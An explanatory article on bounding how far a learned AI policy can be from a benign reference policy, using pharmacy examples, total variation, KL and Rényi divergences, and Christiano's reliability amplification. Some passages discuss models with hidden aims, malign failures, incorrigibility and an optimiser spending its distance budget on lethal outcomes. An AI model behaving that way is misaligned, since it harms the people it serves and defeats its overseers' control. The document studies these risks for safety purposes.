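# How to bound the distance between a learned policy and a benign reference policy

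## What it means for a learned policy to be close to a benign one

People who work on AI safety often argue that a trained system is safe because it behaves almost like something that would never do serious harm. For example, a developer trains a model to imitate careful people, or keeps it close to an earlier model that has caused no trouble, and infers that the new model will cause little trouble either. A distance bound makes this argument exact. It sets a numerical limit on how far a learned policy's behaviour can be from a harmless policy's, and this limits the probability of harm. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, formally defined the problem in 2016. The following pharmacy example introduces the terms in his definition.

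A policy is a rule that gives, for each input, a probability distribution over outputs. A pharmacist's policy, for example, gives the probability that she hands over each possible package for each possible prescription. These are probabilities because she may fill the same prescription with the branded drug on Monday and the generic one on Tuesday. A language model is also a policy, with a text as input and a continuation as output. A learned policy is one produced by training.

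Now suppose an agency sends the pharmacy a pharmacist chosen at random each morning. Each pharmacist has their own way of handling every prescription that might arrive that day, so the agency is drawing a whole policy from a distribution over policies. In machine learning, the draw happens during training. Two runs with the same code and data but different random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices in training) produce different policies.

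A benign policy does nothing seriously harmful on any input. A benign pharmacist, for example, never hands over a lethal dose, even if the prescription is garbled or was forged by someone who wants the customer dead. The condition restricts only serious harm, so she may still be slow, run out of stock, or send half her customers away. An unsafe event is a set of outputs that must not occur, here the lethal doses, and a benign policy gives it probability zero on every input.

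The reference policy is the policy from which we measure the distance. It may be benign, but often it only approximates a benign policy. For example, a pharmacy might compare a new recruit with a statistical model of a trusted colleague. The model is fitted to the colleague's past work, which doesn't show how she would have handled a prescription that never came in.

### Total variation distance and coupling

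Christiano measured closeness by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For distributions P and Q over a finite set of outputs,

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where the maximum runs over all sets A of outputs and the sum over all single outputs y. The factor of one half is there because any probability that P has in excess on some outputs it must lack on others, so the sum counts each discrepancy twice. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no output in common.

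The distance is easy to compute when there are only two outcomes. Suppose one coin lands heads with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.53. Heads and tails each contribute 0.03 to the sum, and half the total is 0.03. For coins with heads probabilities p and q, the distance is always |p − q|. Levin uses this case in *Coupling*, a set of slides for an American Mathematical Society short course, to show a second meaning of this distance.

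A coupling of two distributions is a way of drawing from both at once so that each draw, taken alone, still follows its own distribution. Suppose one coin lands heads with probability p = 0.50 and another with probability q = 0.53. If someone tosses them separately, the results differ with probability p + q − 2pq = 0.50, even though the coins are nearly identical, because the tosses are independent. Another coupling decides both tosses with a single random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first coin shows heads when the number is below 0.50, and the second when it is below 0.53. Each coin keeps its original probability of heads, but the two disagree only when the number lands between 0.50 and 0.53, which happens 3% of the time.

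That 3% equals the distance because, as Levin states in general form, the total variation distance between two distributions is the smallest probability of disagreement that any coupling can achieve. No coupling can go lower, because if the first draw is more likely than the second to land in some set A, the probability that the first is in A while the second is outside it must be at least the difference between those two probabilities. With many outcomes, a coupling can reach the minimum by using the overlap between the two distributions' bar charts, which has total weight 1 − ε when the distance is ε. With probability 1 − ε, it draws one output from the overlap and uses it for both; with probability ε, it draws separately from what is left of each chart.

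For safety this reading is the useful one. If a learned policy lies at distance 0.01 from a benign pharmacist on some prescription, one can picture the two of them side by side, handing over the same package 99 times in 100. About the remaining case the distance gives no information at all: it could be the wrong brand of cough syrup or a fatal overdose. Since the benign pharmacist hands over a lethal dose with probability zero, the learned policy does so with probability at most 0.01. If the reference itself carries some risk, the limit becomes

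P(unsafe event) ≤ Q(unsafe event) + ε,

with P for the learned policy and Q for the reference. A limit of this kind is an event bound. Other distances give event bounds of other shapes, some of them much tighter for rare events.

### Christiano's definition

Christiano called a distribution over policies ε-close to benign if it is within total variation distance ε of some benign distribution, meaning one made up only of benign policies. The formula is the same as for single outputs, but it now applies to whole policies. He pictured the distribution as a mixture in which a draw yields a benign policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one, which will do as much harm as it can, with probability ε.

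A distribution D over policies lies within ε of some benign distribution exactly when it puts weight at least 1 − ε on benign policies. Suppose first that D lies within ε of a benign distribution B. The part that D and B share has weight at least 1 − ε and contains only policies that B can produce, all of which are benign. The rest of D has weight at most ε and may contain anything, so a cautious analyst treats it as adversarial. Conversely, if D is a mixture with weight 1 − ε on benign policies, discarding the rest and rescaling gives a benign distribution at distance at most ε from D.

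The smallest ε for which the definition holds is therefore the probability of drawing a policy that is not benign. If an agency picks one of 200 pharmacists at random, and two of them would poison someone under some circumstances, the agency is 0.01-close to benign and no closer. Those two count fully toward ε whether they would poison every customer or only one in a thousand.

Christiano used a distribution over policies interchangeably with its average, the single policy that draws a new policy for each input and then samples an output from it. This is valid for one decision, because the averaged policy stays within ε of the averaged benign policy on every input, so the event bound above applies. Several decisions require more care, because we cannot tell from the average whether harm comes from one bad policy or from a small rate of lapses in all of them.

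### Ten decisions, each bad with probability 1%

Christiano needed the definition for a plan to build strong agents out of weak ones. In what he calls capability amplification, someone splits a hard task into parts, gives each part to a copy of a fast, weak agent, and combines the answers. Together, the many calls to the weak agent act as one slower, stronger agent. *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of a medical diagnosis, in which one copy of a language model gathers the symptoms, another matches them with known conditions, and a third suggests tests or treatments.

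The stronger agent may well be less reliable than its parts. In Christiano's example, the strong agent combines ten decisions, each bad with probability 1%, and a single bad decision spoils the whole. He put the probability of failure at 10%, which is the sum of the ten probabilities and an upper limit however the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the exact probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.0956, the 9.6% that CeSIA gives. The sum is slightly higher because it counts cases with two or more bad decisions more than once.

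A failure rate of 9.6% might be tolerable for some purposes, but it grows when the step is repeated, as planned, with each strong agent serving as the weak part of the next. Assuming independence again, two layers use 100 decisions and fail with probability 63%, while three layers use 1,000 and fail almost every time. A lower starting rate only delays this. At one failure per million decisions, six layers that each multiply the number of decisions by ten also fail with probability 63%. Christiano therefore posed a second problem, which he called reliability amplification. Given a distribution over policies that is ε-close to benign, the task is to build another of similar ability that is δ-close, with δ much smaller than ε. He proposed having several agents vote on one another's suggestions.

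### Which policy, which output, which input

The independence assumption in that calculation leaves a choice unstated, because a 1% rate is ambiguous unless we specify what it is 1% of. A learned policy's behavior depends on chance at three points: training produces one of many possible policies, the policy receives one of many possible inputs, and it samples an output.

Imagine three pharmacies in which a random customer on a random day receives a lethal dose with probability 1%.

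- At the first, one agency pharmacist in a hundred poisons every customer and the others poison nobody.
- At the second, all the pharmacists are alike, and each of them slips on 1% of packages, whatever the prescription.
- At the third, the pharmacists are again alike and never slip at random, but 1% of prescriptions contain a misprint that all of them misread every time.

The risk for a single random customer is the same in all three cases, but the risk over ten decisions differs. The table gives the probability that at least one of the ten decisions is harmful.

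| Source of the 1% | Ten random inputs, one policy | Ten random inputs, a fresh policy for each | One random input ten times, one policy | Inputs picked by an opponent, one policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which policy | 1% | 9.6% | 1% | 1% |
| Which output | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Which input | 9.6% | 9.6% | 1% | 100% |

If the only randomness is in which policy is drawn, Christiano's figure holds only if a new policy is drawn for each decision. If one pharmacist serves all ten customers, the risk of any deaths is back to 1%, but in that 1% of cases all ten customers die.

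By his definition, the first pharmacy is 0.01-close to benign. The definition excludes the third because every pharmacist there will do serious harm on some input, so the probability of drawing a policy that is not benign is 1. The second is harder to classify because, taken literally, the definition counts none of its pharmacists as benign, but on every prescription each of them is within 0.01 of a benign colleague. Whether this pharmacy counts as close depends on what one compares.

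Failures of the first kind may not be common, since most mistakes seem to be related to the question. Christiano's example was a person who, on one day in a million, feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Several copies of that person can guard against this, since they are unlikely to have the urge on the same day. Copies would not help against a clever argument that persuades the person to commit sabotage, because it would persuade every copy. Christiano treated such inputs as a separate problem, security amplification, and insisted that a benign policy must be benign on all inputs.

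The same distinctions arise in measuring language models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's test score into prediction noise, which comes from sampling different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the selection of questions. Repeated runs on the same questions don't reveal the data noise. Suppose that two models always repeat their answers exactly, and that one gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other 52. The selection of questions alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 5, so the lead is little evidence that the second model is better. In paired comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that prediction noise was typically larger than data noise. This finding about average scores does not carry over to rare disasters, where one kind of input may account for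 all the harm.

Wang counts variation between training seeds as prediction noise. A distance bound should separate seed variation from sampling variation, because a developer can sample a million outputs from a finished model but can seldom train it many times. *Signal and Noise* (2025) isolates the effect of the seed by training several models with the same configuration and different seeds, averaging each model's scores over its last few checkpoints (copies saved late in training), and taking the standard deviation across models. This costs too much at large scale, so the paper instead uses the variation among the final checkpoints of a single run. That may be a good estimate of typical fluctuations in a score, but it cannot reveal that one run in a hundred would have ended in a dangerous policy. Even ten full training runs would miss such a case about 90% of the time.

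### Present use, and the order of the steps

The same idea appears in the reinforcement learning of language models, where developers reward a model for good answers and penalise it for moving away from a base model that has only learned to predict text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) wrote in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that all cutting-edge language models of the time were trained this way. The base model is the reference policy, and it at best approximates people trusted to avoid certain bad outcomes.

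Bounding the distance between a learned policy and a benign one starts with choosing the benign policy and the object to compare with it, then a distance measure, then the inputs the bound must cover. The next step is to derive the bound from training or sampling, allow for any gap between the reference and a truly benign policy, and confirm the bound with samples. One can then sum the bound over many inputs and, if the total is too large, try to reduce the distance by combining several policies.

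## Choosing the benign policy and the object to compare with it

The distance between a learned policy and benign behaviour depends on two choices. The first is whether to measure from a single named policy or from the nearest policy in the set of benign ones. The second is whether to compare whole policies or only what they do on each input. Either choice can change the distance from 1% to nearly 100% for the same system.

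### One named policy or the whole benign set

In the earlier example, the agency has 200 pharmacists, two of whom would poison someone under some circumstances. Suppose the pharmacy chooses one trusted pharmacist, Anna, as its reference. The agency sends Anna on one day in 200, so the distance between its distribution and one that always sends her is 0.995. The distance is this large only because Anna has 199 colleagues, 197 of whom are as harmless as she is.

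The distance to the nearest benign distribution is just 0.01, the probability of drawing a poisoner. As a formula, if p is the probability that a draw from a distribution A over policies is not benign, then

min TV(A, B) = p,

where the minimum runs over all benign distributions B.

Conditioning A on the draw being benign, by the discarding and rescaling already described, gives a benign distribution at distance exactly p from A. No benign distribution B is closer, because the event "the draw is not benign" has probability p under A and zero under B. When p = 1, there is nothing left to condition on, and every B is at distance 1 from A.

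For the agency, conditioning means removing the two poisoners from the list and dividing their days equally among the other 198. Other replacements work equally well. The agency could give those days to Anna, or to someone who turns every customer away, and the new distribution would still be benign and 0.01 from the old one.

Measuring to the whole set of benign policies gives the smaller number, but that distance equals the probability we wanted to bound. To compute it, an analyst needs a way to recognise policies that are not benign, and with that the analyst can count the bad policies directly and doesn't need a distance. A named reference policy avoids this problem because one can compare the probabilities that two policies give to their outputs without judging whether any output is harmful. If the named policy is benign, it belongs to the set, so a small distance from it guarantees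 a small distance from the set. However, a policy can be far from the named policy and still be close to the set, as Anna's colleagues show.

Some researchers pursue the set directly. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, plans to build an estimator, robust to adversaries, of how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Christiano earlier described a similar goal, a model that never gives an output that a sufficiently capable overseer would judge catastrophically bad. Both plans need a reliable judge of harm instead of the reliable reference that a distance bound requires.

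### Whole policies or behaviour on each input

Closeness between whole policies carries over, as noted earlier, to the averaged policy on every input. To see why, write π(E | x) for the probability that policy π gives to a set of outputs E on input x, and Ā(E | x) for the average of this over policies drawn from A. Then, for any benign distribution B,

Ā(E | x) − B̄(E | x) = Σ (A(π) − B(π)) π(E | x) ≤ TV(A, B).

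The inequality holds because π(E | x) lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is largest when π(E | x) is 1 for every policy that A draws more often than B does and 0 for all the others. The averaged policy B̄ is benign on each input, since an average of zeros is zero.

The converse is false. Suppose there are only 100 possible prescriptions, and each pharmacist fills 99 of them correctly but gives a lethal dose for the remaining one, which is chosen at random for each pharmacist. On any given prescription 1% of pharmacists fail, so the averaged policy is within 0.01 of a benign one on every input. But every pharmacist gives a lethal dose for some prescription, so no draw is benign, and by the formula above the distance between whole policies is 1. A customer with one prescription has a 1% chance of receiving a lethal dose, but an inspector who presents all 100 to any one pharmacist will always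 receive exactly one.

Between these extremes, let p(x) be the probability that a drawn policy is harmful on input x. The probability p that it is harmful somewhere satisfies

max p(x) ≤ p ≤ Σ p(x).

The lower limit is exact when the same few policies fail on every input, and the upper limit is exact when no policy fails on more than one. The upper limit quickly becomes uninformative as the number of inputs grows. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 2.5 billion possible two-token prompts. If the failure rate on each were one in a billion, the upper limit would be 2.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

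Comparing input by input can also miss harm that comes from a combination of outputs. One critic of Christiano's approach gave the example of an AI for which it is very important to respond in the same way to two different observations. In the pharmacy, suppose a patient comes in every morning and every evening, and either of two drugs is safe alone but taking both on one day is fatal. Half of the benign pharmacists give the first drug at both visits, and the other half give the second drug at both. Each learned pharmacist also always gives the same drug in the morning and the same drug in the evening, but the two choices are independent. At either visit, half of the pharmacists in each group give the first drug, so the distance on each input is zero. Yet half of the learned pharmacists kill the patient. The distance between the two distributions over whole policies is 0.5, which reveals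 the problem. A richer description of the input also reveals it. If the evening prescription comes with a record of the morning's drug, the learned pharmacists differ from the benign ones by 0.5 on that input.

Comparing whole policies poses a particular problem for language models because nearly all of them give every possible text a probability above zero, including the texts that constitute an unsafe event. If a benign policy must have zero probability of harm, no such model is benign, and every distribution over these models is at distance 1 from any distribution over benign policies. The usual solution is to count a policy as benign if its probability of harm is at most some small tolerance τ on every input. If a randomly drawn policy meets this standard with probability at least 1 − ε, then the probability of harm on any single input is at most ε + τ.

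A developer with one finished model can't observe the distribution it came from, so the input-by-input comparison is often the only one available. Common training methods also use it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes policy constraint methods, which keep a learned policy close to the behaviour policy that generated the training data. These methods measure the divergence between the two policies separately in each state.

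### The all-or-nothing objection

The whole-policy definition fits best if each policy is either trustworthy throughout or a saboteur. A commenter on Christiano's post asked why failure should take this form. Christiano's plan seemed to need agents with a small probability of failure on every input, because combining agents makes failure more likely on any question that most of them get wrong. For example, if three agents each independently fail on a question 90% of the time, a majority of them fails about 97% of the time.

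The commenter saw a dilemma in how an agent could become incorrigible, which means roughly that it no longer lets people correct it. If inputs can cause this, some inputs should cause it almost every time. If the agent sees only inputs too small and simple to cause it, the agent should never become incorrigible, and there is no failure probability left to reduce.

Christiano agreed that he was making the assumption. His definition required benign policies to be benign on all inputs, and he left the rest to security amplification. He did not explain in his reply why a failure would be independent of the input.

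In a separate discussion he suggested that one possible source is the model's internal randomness, which he expected to give a trained model some probability of behaving malignly on any given input. That would be a failure without a trigger, but not an all-or-nothing one, since the same model may behave well on the next sample. Such a model resembles the pharmacists who each slip on 1% of packages, and an input-by-input bound describes both better than a whole-policy bound does. Christiano himself used the input-by-input reading in *control and security*, an exchange on the Alignment Forum, where he described reliability amplification as raising the probability of success on any fixed input and added that there may be other inputs on which an agent always fails.

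The objection therefore seems right about most errors of judgement. The all-or-nothing picture is more plausible for accidents of training, for example if one run in a hundred produces a model with a hidden aim. A developer who worries about such accidents should compare whole policies. For slips in sampling, comparing the policies on each input is enough. For failures on rare inputs, the developer must separately decide which inputs the bound covers.

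### Malign and incompetent failures

Under either comparison, the distance depends on which failures count against a policy. In 2018 Christiano distinguished two kinds. In an incompetent failure, a system performs poorly in a novel situation because it does not know how to handle it. It may behave erratically, or an outsider may exploit it. In a malign failure, the system still behaves competently but pursues a goal that nobody intended. Christiano called incompetent failures "benign", which is confusing here because such failures can be fatal, and a benign policy, as defined above, never causes serious harm.

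The choice can change the distance a good deal. Suppose the agency's list of 200 includes the two poisoners and six well-meaning pharmacists who would hand over a lethal dose if a prescription used an unfamiliar unit. The agency is then 0.01-close to benign if only malign failures count, and 0.04-close if all serious harm counts.

Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate incompetent failures in the worst case, and he concentrated on malign failures for two reasons. First, they are worse. Incompetence creates openings for accidents and attackers, but it does not systematically work against human values the way a competent system with the wrong goal does. Second, malign failures may be easier to detect. Training makes a model intelligent only in the parts it exercises, so a model that pursues a bad goal intelligently has to use machinery that also runs on ordinary training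 data. Someone who could read that machinery might find the problem without seeing the input that triggers it.

He also admitted that the distinction is not always clear. A system might predict a person's preferences and then search all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A slightly wrong prediction is an ordinary mistake, but a powerful search will find strategies that score well because of it. Similarly, a pharmacist who slightly misjudged how her customers weigh pain against risk, and then searched hard enough for the treatment with the least pain, might settle on a lethal dose of morphine. Her error was one of competence, but the result is the same as if she had wanted to kill them. The distinction also blurs when there is an attacker. If a murderer forges a prescription and a careless pharmacist fills it, she fails through incompetence, but the murderer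 chose the outcome deliberately.

Christiano hoped to make the line clearer by aiming for corrigible behaviour, which leaves people in effective control, rather than optimal behaviour, but he called this hope highly speculative. In a later exchange he proposed the narrower aim of avoiding failures from which people could never recover, even if they happened in the laboratory. A system could then keep a very wide margin around anything irreversible, provided that the margin does not make its task much harder and that training can select for it. The critic who raised the problem of combined outputs doubted that this would work for large tasks. The critic argued that if an AI is helping to prevent a nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe is part of all its reasoning, so nobody can treat it as a separate, easier requirement.

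To use a distance bound, the analyst therefore has to define the unsafe event before choosing the reference policy. A toxicologist can recognise a lethal dose in a package, but "pursuing an unintended goal" describes how a policy arrives at its outputs, and two policies with identical outputs might differ in it. Distances between output distributions don't measure that difference, so an analyst who wants a bound to exclude malign behaviour has to list the outputs through which that behaviour would do damage.

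### Candidates for the reference

People know more about a human demonstrator than about any other reference. They have seen her in many situations, they understand her motives, and they can ask her to explain herself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of Christiano's plan, granted that an exact imitation of a human would have the same alignment properties as that human, and he was willing to call some particular people reasonably aligned. But people are not benign on every input. Christiano wrote that human judgement can go surprisingly wrong because of trickery, threats or bugs in the interface that collects it, and a competent imitator would go wrong on the same inputs. It is also impossible to observe directly how likely a human is to take each possible action. A pharmacist, for example, fills a given prescription once, and the record doesn't show how often she would have done something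 else. Analysts therefore usually replace the demonstrator with a fitted imitation, and the bound then needs a separate allowance for the imitation's errors.

A pretrained base model avoids this problem, because a developer can compute the probability it gives to any text. The developer can also trust it to continue a text roughly as the writers in its training data would. But those writers include fraudsters and poisoners, and a prompt that reads like the opening of a poisoner's diary makes a harmful continuation more likely. Suppose the base model produces dangerous instructions 5% of the time on such a prompt. The event bound for a learned policy at distance 0.01 is then 6%, and 5 percentage points of that come from the base model.

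An earlier checkpoint, or an earlier model already in use, has a track record. If it has answered ten million questions without serious harm, that is good evidence that it is safe on similar questions, but much weaker evidence that it is safe on new kinds. The record may also depend heavily on circumstances. For example, a model may never have damaged a server because it never had access to one. A flaw that entered training before the checkpoint will be present in both models, so it adds nothing to the distance between them.

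Developers who use checkpoints as references have to be careful about replacing them. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from the first model to the last is at most the sum of the steps between them. If each new version is within 0.02 of the one before, the bound on that sum reaches 1 after 50 versions. Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so the bound then places no limit on how far the current model is from the original, which is the one with the good record. Keeping the original model as the reference throughout avoids this drift, but it requires every later version to stay close to an old one.

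Training a model without certain data offers assurance about what it can do, whatever its motives. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered language models' training data to remove knowledge that might help someone make biological weapons, and released the filtered models alongside unfiltered ones. One filter removed only 0.94% of the documents from pretraining and 2.02% from annealing, a later training phase. Filtering in several stages usually did less damage to general knowledge than single-stage filtering, but was slightly less effective at lowering scores on WMDP-Bio, a test of knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

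Such a model can be an excellent reference for one unsafe event. If a dangerous procedure involves 20 decisions with four plausible options each, and the filtered model can only guess, it gets all 20 right with probability 0.25²⁰, or about one in a trillion. But the model is no safer than any other base model on frauds, threats and everything else that the filter left in, and the low probability doesn't apply if a user pastes the missing information into the prompt. The bound therefore has to specify both the event and the inputs.

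### The reference must also be useful

A policy that refuses every request is benign, and it is almost worthless as a reference. The reason is that a distance bound limits help in the same way as it limits harm. For any score f between 0 and 1,

|average of f under P − average of f under Q| ≤ TV(P, Q).

Suppose usefulness is the share of customers who leave with the right medicine. If the reference turns everyone away, a learned policy within 0.01 of it in total variation distance gives at most 1% of customers the right medicine. If the reference does so for 90% of customers, the learned policy can do so for at most 91%. A tight bound in this distance is therefore possible only if the reference is already about as useful as the policy the developer wants. Christiano requires reliability amplification to preserve ability, which rules out refusing everything.

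A reference can also be unhelpful because it doesn't favour good actions over bad ones. *Reinforcement Learning* considers a uniform behaviour policy, which picks every action equally often. The best policy may choose a single action in each state, and a constraint to stay close to the uniform policy can prevent this. With 50 possible actions, the uniform policy picks the best one 2% of the time, so a policy within 0.1 of it can pick the best one at most 12% of the time.

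An overly cautious reference policy causes a different problem. Cohen and colleagues studied a deliberately pessimistic imitator of a trusted person. The imitator's action probabilities can add up to less than 1, and in an extreme case they are all zero. Cohen and colleagues measured distance by KL divergence, which is infinite whenever a policy does something that its reference never does, so in that extreme case every policy that acts at all would be infinitely far from the imitator. They therefore let the learned policy decline to act as well. It can then stay close to the cautious reference, but how much work it gets done depends on how often the reference acts.

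## Choosing a measure of distance

For a given reference policy and unsafe event, the measure of distance determines how tightly a small distance limits harm. A bound on total variation distance allows the same absolute increase in risk whether the reference policy prescribes a lethal dose once in a hundred prescriptions or once in a billion. The other common measures compare the two policies' probabilities by their ratio, so bounding them can keep a rare event rare under the learned policy.

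For a fixed input, let P(y) be the probability that the learned policy outputs y, and Q(y) the probability that the reference policy does.

- KL divergence from the learned policy's side, KL(P||Q) = Σ P(y) ln[P(y)/Q(y)], is the average log ratio over outputs that the learned policy produces.
- KL divergence from the reference's side, KL(Q||P) = Σ Q(y) ln[Q(y)/P(y)], is the average of the opposite log ratio over outputs that the reference produces.
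- Chi-squared divergence, χ²(P||Q) = Σ [P(y) − Q(y)]²/Q(y), also equals Σ P(y)²/Q(y) − 1, which is the average ratio over the learned policy's outputs, minus 1.
- Order-2 Rényi divergence, D₂(P||Q) = ln(1 + χ²), is the logarithm of that average ratio.
- Max-divergence, D∞(P||Q) = max ln[P(y)/Q(y)], is the largest log ratio on any single output.

With natural logarithms, all of these except chi-squared are in nats. A log ratio of 1 nat means the learned policy is e ≈ 2.72 times as likely as the reference to produce the output.

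Suppose the reference pharmacist Q gives the generic drug 90% of the time and the branded one 10%, while the learned policy P gives them 80% and 20%. The total variation distance is 0.1. KL(P||Q) is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.044 nats, and KL(Q||P) is 0.037. Chi-squared is 0.111, so order-2 Rényi divergence is ln(1 + 0.111) = 0.105. Max-divergence is ln 2 = 0.69, because the learned policy gives the branded drug twice as often.

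The order 0.044 < 0.105 < 0.69 follows from the inequality KL(P||Q) ≤ D₂ ≤ D∞, which holds for any two distributions. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, which never exceeds the logarithm of the maximum. A limit on max-divergence therefore implies the same limit on the other two, but a limit on either of those does not imply the same limit on max-divergence.

### From a distance to an event bound

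Let q be the probability of the unsafe event under the reference policy, and p its probability under the learned policy. To turn a bound on the distance into a limit on p, we can sort all outputs into two bins, harmful and harmless, and compare only how often each policy's outputs fall in each bin. Sorting can hide differences between the policies but can't create them, so none of the distance measures increases. This is called the data-processing inequality. So if the full divergence is at most κ, the divergence between the two-bin distributions, which depends only on p and q, is also at most κ.

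For KL(P||Q) the condition is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ κ.

The largest p has no simple formula, but you can find it quickly with a calculator. For q = 0.000001 and κ = 1, trying p = 0.095 gives a first term of 0.095 × ln 95,000 = 1.089 and a second term of 0.905 × ln 0.905 = −0.090. Their sum is 0.999, so the largest p is just above 0.095.

For chi-squared, the two bins give (p − q)²/[q(1 − q)] ≤ χ². Since order-2 Rényi divergence is ln(1 + χ²), a budget of κ nats means χ² ≤ e^κ − 1, and so

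p ≤ q + √[q(1 − q)(e^κ − 1)].

At 1 nat, this bound is 0.000001 + √0.000001718 ≈ 0.0013. A slightly looser bound, p ≤ √(q e^κ), is easier to remember and gives 0.0016. At 10 nats, both give 0.148.

The simplest case is max-divergence, where every output is at most e^κ times as likely under P as under Q. Summing over the harmful outputs gives p ≤ e^κ q. For KL(Q||P), p and q swap places in the first condition, and when q is tiny the resulting condition is almost exactly −ln(1 − p) ≤ κ.

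The table gives the largest probability of harm that each measure allows when the reference's probability is one in a million.

| Measure | Limit on p | Budget of 1 nat | Budget of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(reference‖learned) | about 1 − e^(−κ) | 0.63 | 0.99995 |
| KL(learned‖reference) | solve numerically | 0.095 | 0.76 |
| Order-2 Rényi | q + √[q(1 − q)(e^κ − 1)] | 0.0013 | 0.15 |
| Max-divergence | e^κ q | 0.0000027 | 0.022 |

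Total variation distance is not in the table because it is measured in probability rather than nats. A distance of 0.01 gives a limit of 0.010001. The distance would have to be below two in a million to match the limit of 0.0000027 that max-divergence gives at 1 nat.

A policy can reach each limit in the table by multiplying the reference's probability of each harmful output by p/q and scaling down the probabilities of all harmless outputs by a common factor. A budget of 10 nats is not unusually large, since Cohen and colleagues trained a language model with budgets of 10 and 20 nats for a whole conversation. Composition rules determine how the distances at single steps add up to such a total.

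KL(learned||reference) allows so much harm because it is an average. The policy that reaches the limit at 1 nat is 95,000 times as likely as the reference to do harm, a log ratio of 11.5 nats, but only 9.5% of its outputs have that ratio. Reducing the reference's risk, q, helps surprisingly little. A convenient upper limit is (κ + ln 2)/ln(1/q), which depends on q only through its logarithm. If q falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the limit at 1 nat falls from 9.5% to 4.3%, whereas the limit under max-divergence falls a millionfold.

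None of the three measures taken from the learned policy's side gives any protection once κ reaches ln(1/q), because a policy that always does the unsafe thing has a divergence of exactly ln(1/q) under all three. That is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million event, and 10 nats for a behaviour that the reference shows once in 22,026 conversations.

Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(κ/2), converts a KL bound into a total variation bound ε, which can be added to q as before. For a one-in-a-million event at 1 nat, this gives a limit of 0.71, which is valid but more than seven times the limit from the direct calculation.

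### The direction of KL

The two KL divergences differ most when the reference policy never produces a harmful output. If the learned policy gives any harmful output positive probability, KL(learned||reference) is infinite, because it includes the logarithm of that probability divided by zero. Any finite value, however large, therefore means that the learned policy never produces a harmful output either.

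KL(reference||learned) averages over the reference's outputs, and none of those is harmful. It can detect harm only indirectly, because any probability that the learned policy gives to harmful outputs is missing from the harmless ones. If the learned policy does harm with probability p and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference, each harmless output is less likely by a factor of 1 − p, and the divergence is −ln(1 − p). A value of κ therefore allows

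p = 1 − e^(−κ).

For κ = 0.01 this is 0.00995, about what a total variation distance of 0.01 would allow. For κ = 1 it is 63%.

The direction matters because ordinary imitation training minimises the weaker one, KL(demonstrator||model). This penalises the model for giving low probability to actions the demonstrator took, but barely penalises it for giving a small probability to actions she would never take. A penalty during reinforcement learning normally uses the stronger direction, KL(learned||base model), but measures distance from the base model instead of from the demonstrator. KL divergence has no triangle inequality, so even when both of these divergences are small, the divergence between the learned policy and the demonstrator can still be large.

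The stronger direction, KL(learned||reference), still allows the learned policy to lose useful behaviour. Suppose the reference pharmacist dispenses ten drugs equally often on some class of prescriptions, and the learned one dispenses only the first. KL(learned||reference) is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, so a modest budget allows the learned policy to abandon nine-tenths of what the reference does. KL(reference||learned) is infinite, since the reference often dispenses drugs that the learned policy never does. For safety, preventing new behaviour usually matters more, but a developer who also wants the model to keep its old skills may care about KL(reference||learned) too, because it prevents their loss.

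### Why total variation suits Christiano and not an optimiser

Christiano defined closeness to benign by total variation distance. Cohen and colleagues argue that the same distance is a bad way to constrain a reinforcement learner, even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of a trusted person. Both positions are defensible, because defining closeness and constraining a learner are different uses of the distance.

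Their Theorem 2 concerns a policy that maximizes expected reward while staying within a fixed total variation distance of a base policy. If this policy takes some action more often than the base policy does, that action must be optimal for the reward. To prove this by exchange, suppose the policy had raised the probability of an action that was not optimal. A tiny amount of probability could then be moved from that action, and what follows it, to an optimal one. Taking probability from the first action brings the policy closer to the base, and adding it to the optimal one moves the policy away by at most the same amount, so the distance does not grow. But the expected reward increases, which contradicts the assumption that the policy was already the best one allowed.

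A pharmacy example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose the reward is high when customers do not complain. Sending a customer away scores 0.2, the right medicine scores 0.8, and a lethal dose scores 1 because a dead customer cannot complain. The trusted pharmacist gives the right medicine 90% of the time, sends customers away 10% of the time, and never kills anyone. With a total variation budget of 0.01, the best-scoring policy takes one percentage point from sending customers away and gives all of it to lethal doses. Moving that percentage point to the right medicine would also raise the expected reward, but by less, and the total variation distance would be the same.

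Under any finite limit on KL(learned||reference), the policy can't give the lethal dose. It can give the right medicine every time if the limit is at least ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats. This is why Cohen and colleagues prefer KL as a regulariser (a penalty or limit that keeps one policy near another). They also point out that KL rises sharply when an action goes from very unlikely to fairly likely, while a distance based on plain differences in probability may hardly change. If an event's probability rises from 49% to 50%, the two-bin KL divergence is 0.0002 nats. If it rises from one in a million to 1%, the divergence is 0.082 nats, some 400 times as much. The total variation distance is 0.01 in both cases.

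This is consistent with the event bound that Christiano relied on, since the lethal doses in the example occur exactly 1% of the time, as a distance of 0.01 allows. Christiano uses ε to count failures and already assumes that a bad policy would be as harmful as possible, so an optimiser that uses its whole allowance for harm is no worse than he assumed. Cohen and colleagues add that this assumption is realistic when someone gives ε to an optimiser as a budget. Most of a measured distance of 0.01 between two models may be harmless, but there is no basis for hoping so when one of them has been optimised against a total variation constraint with a reward that favours harm.

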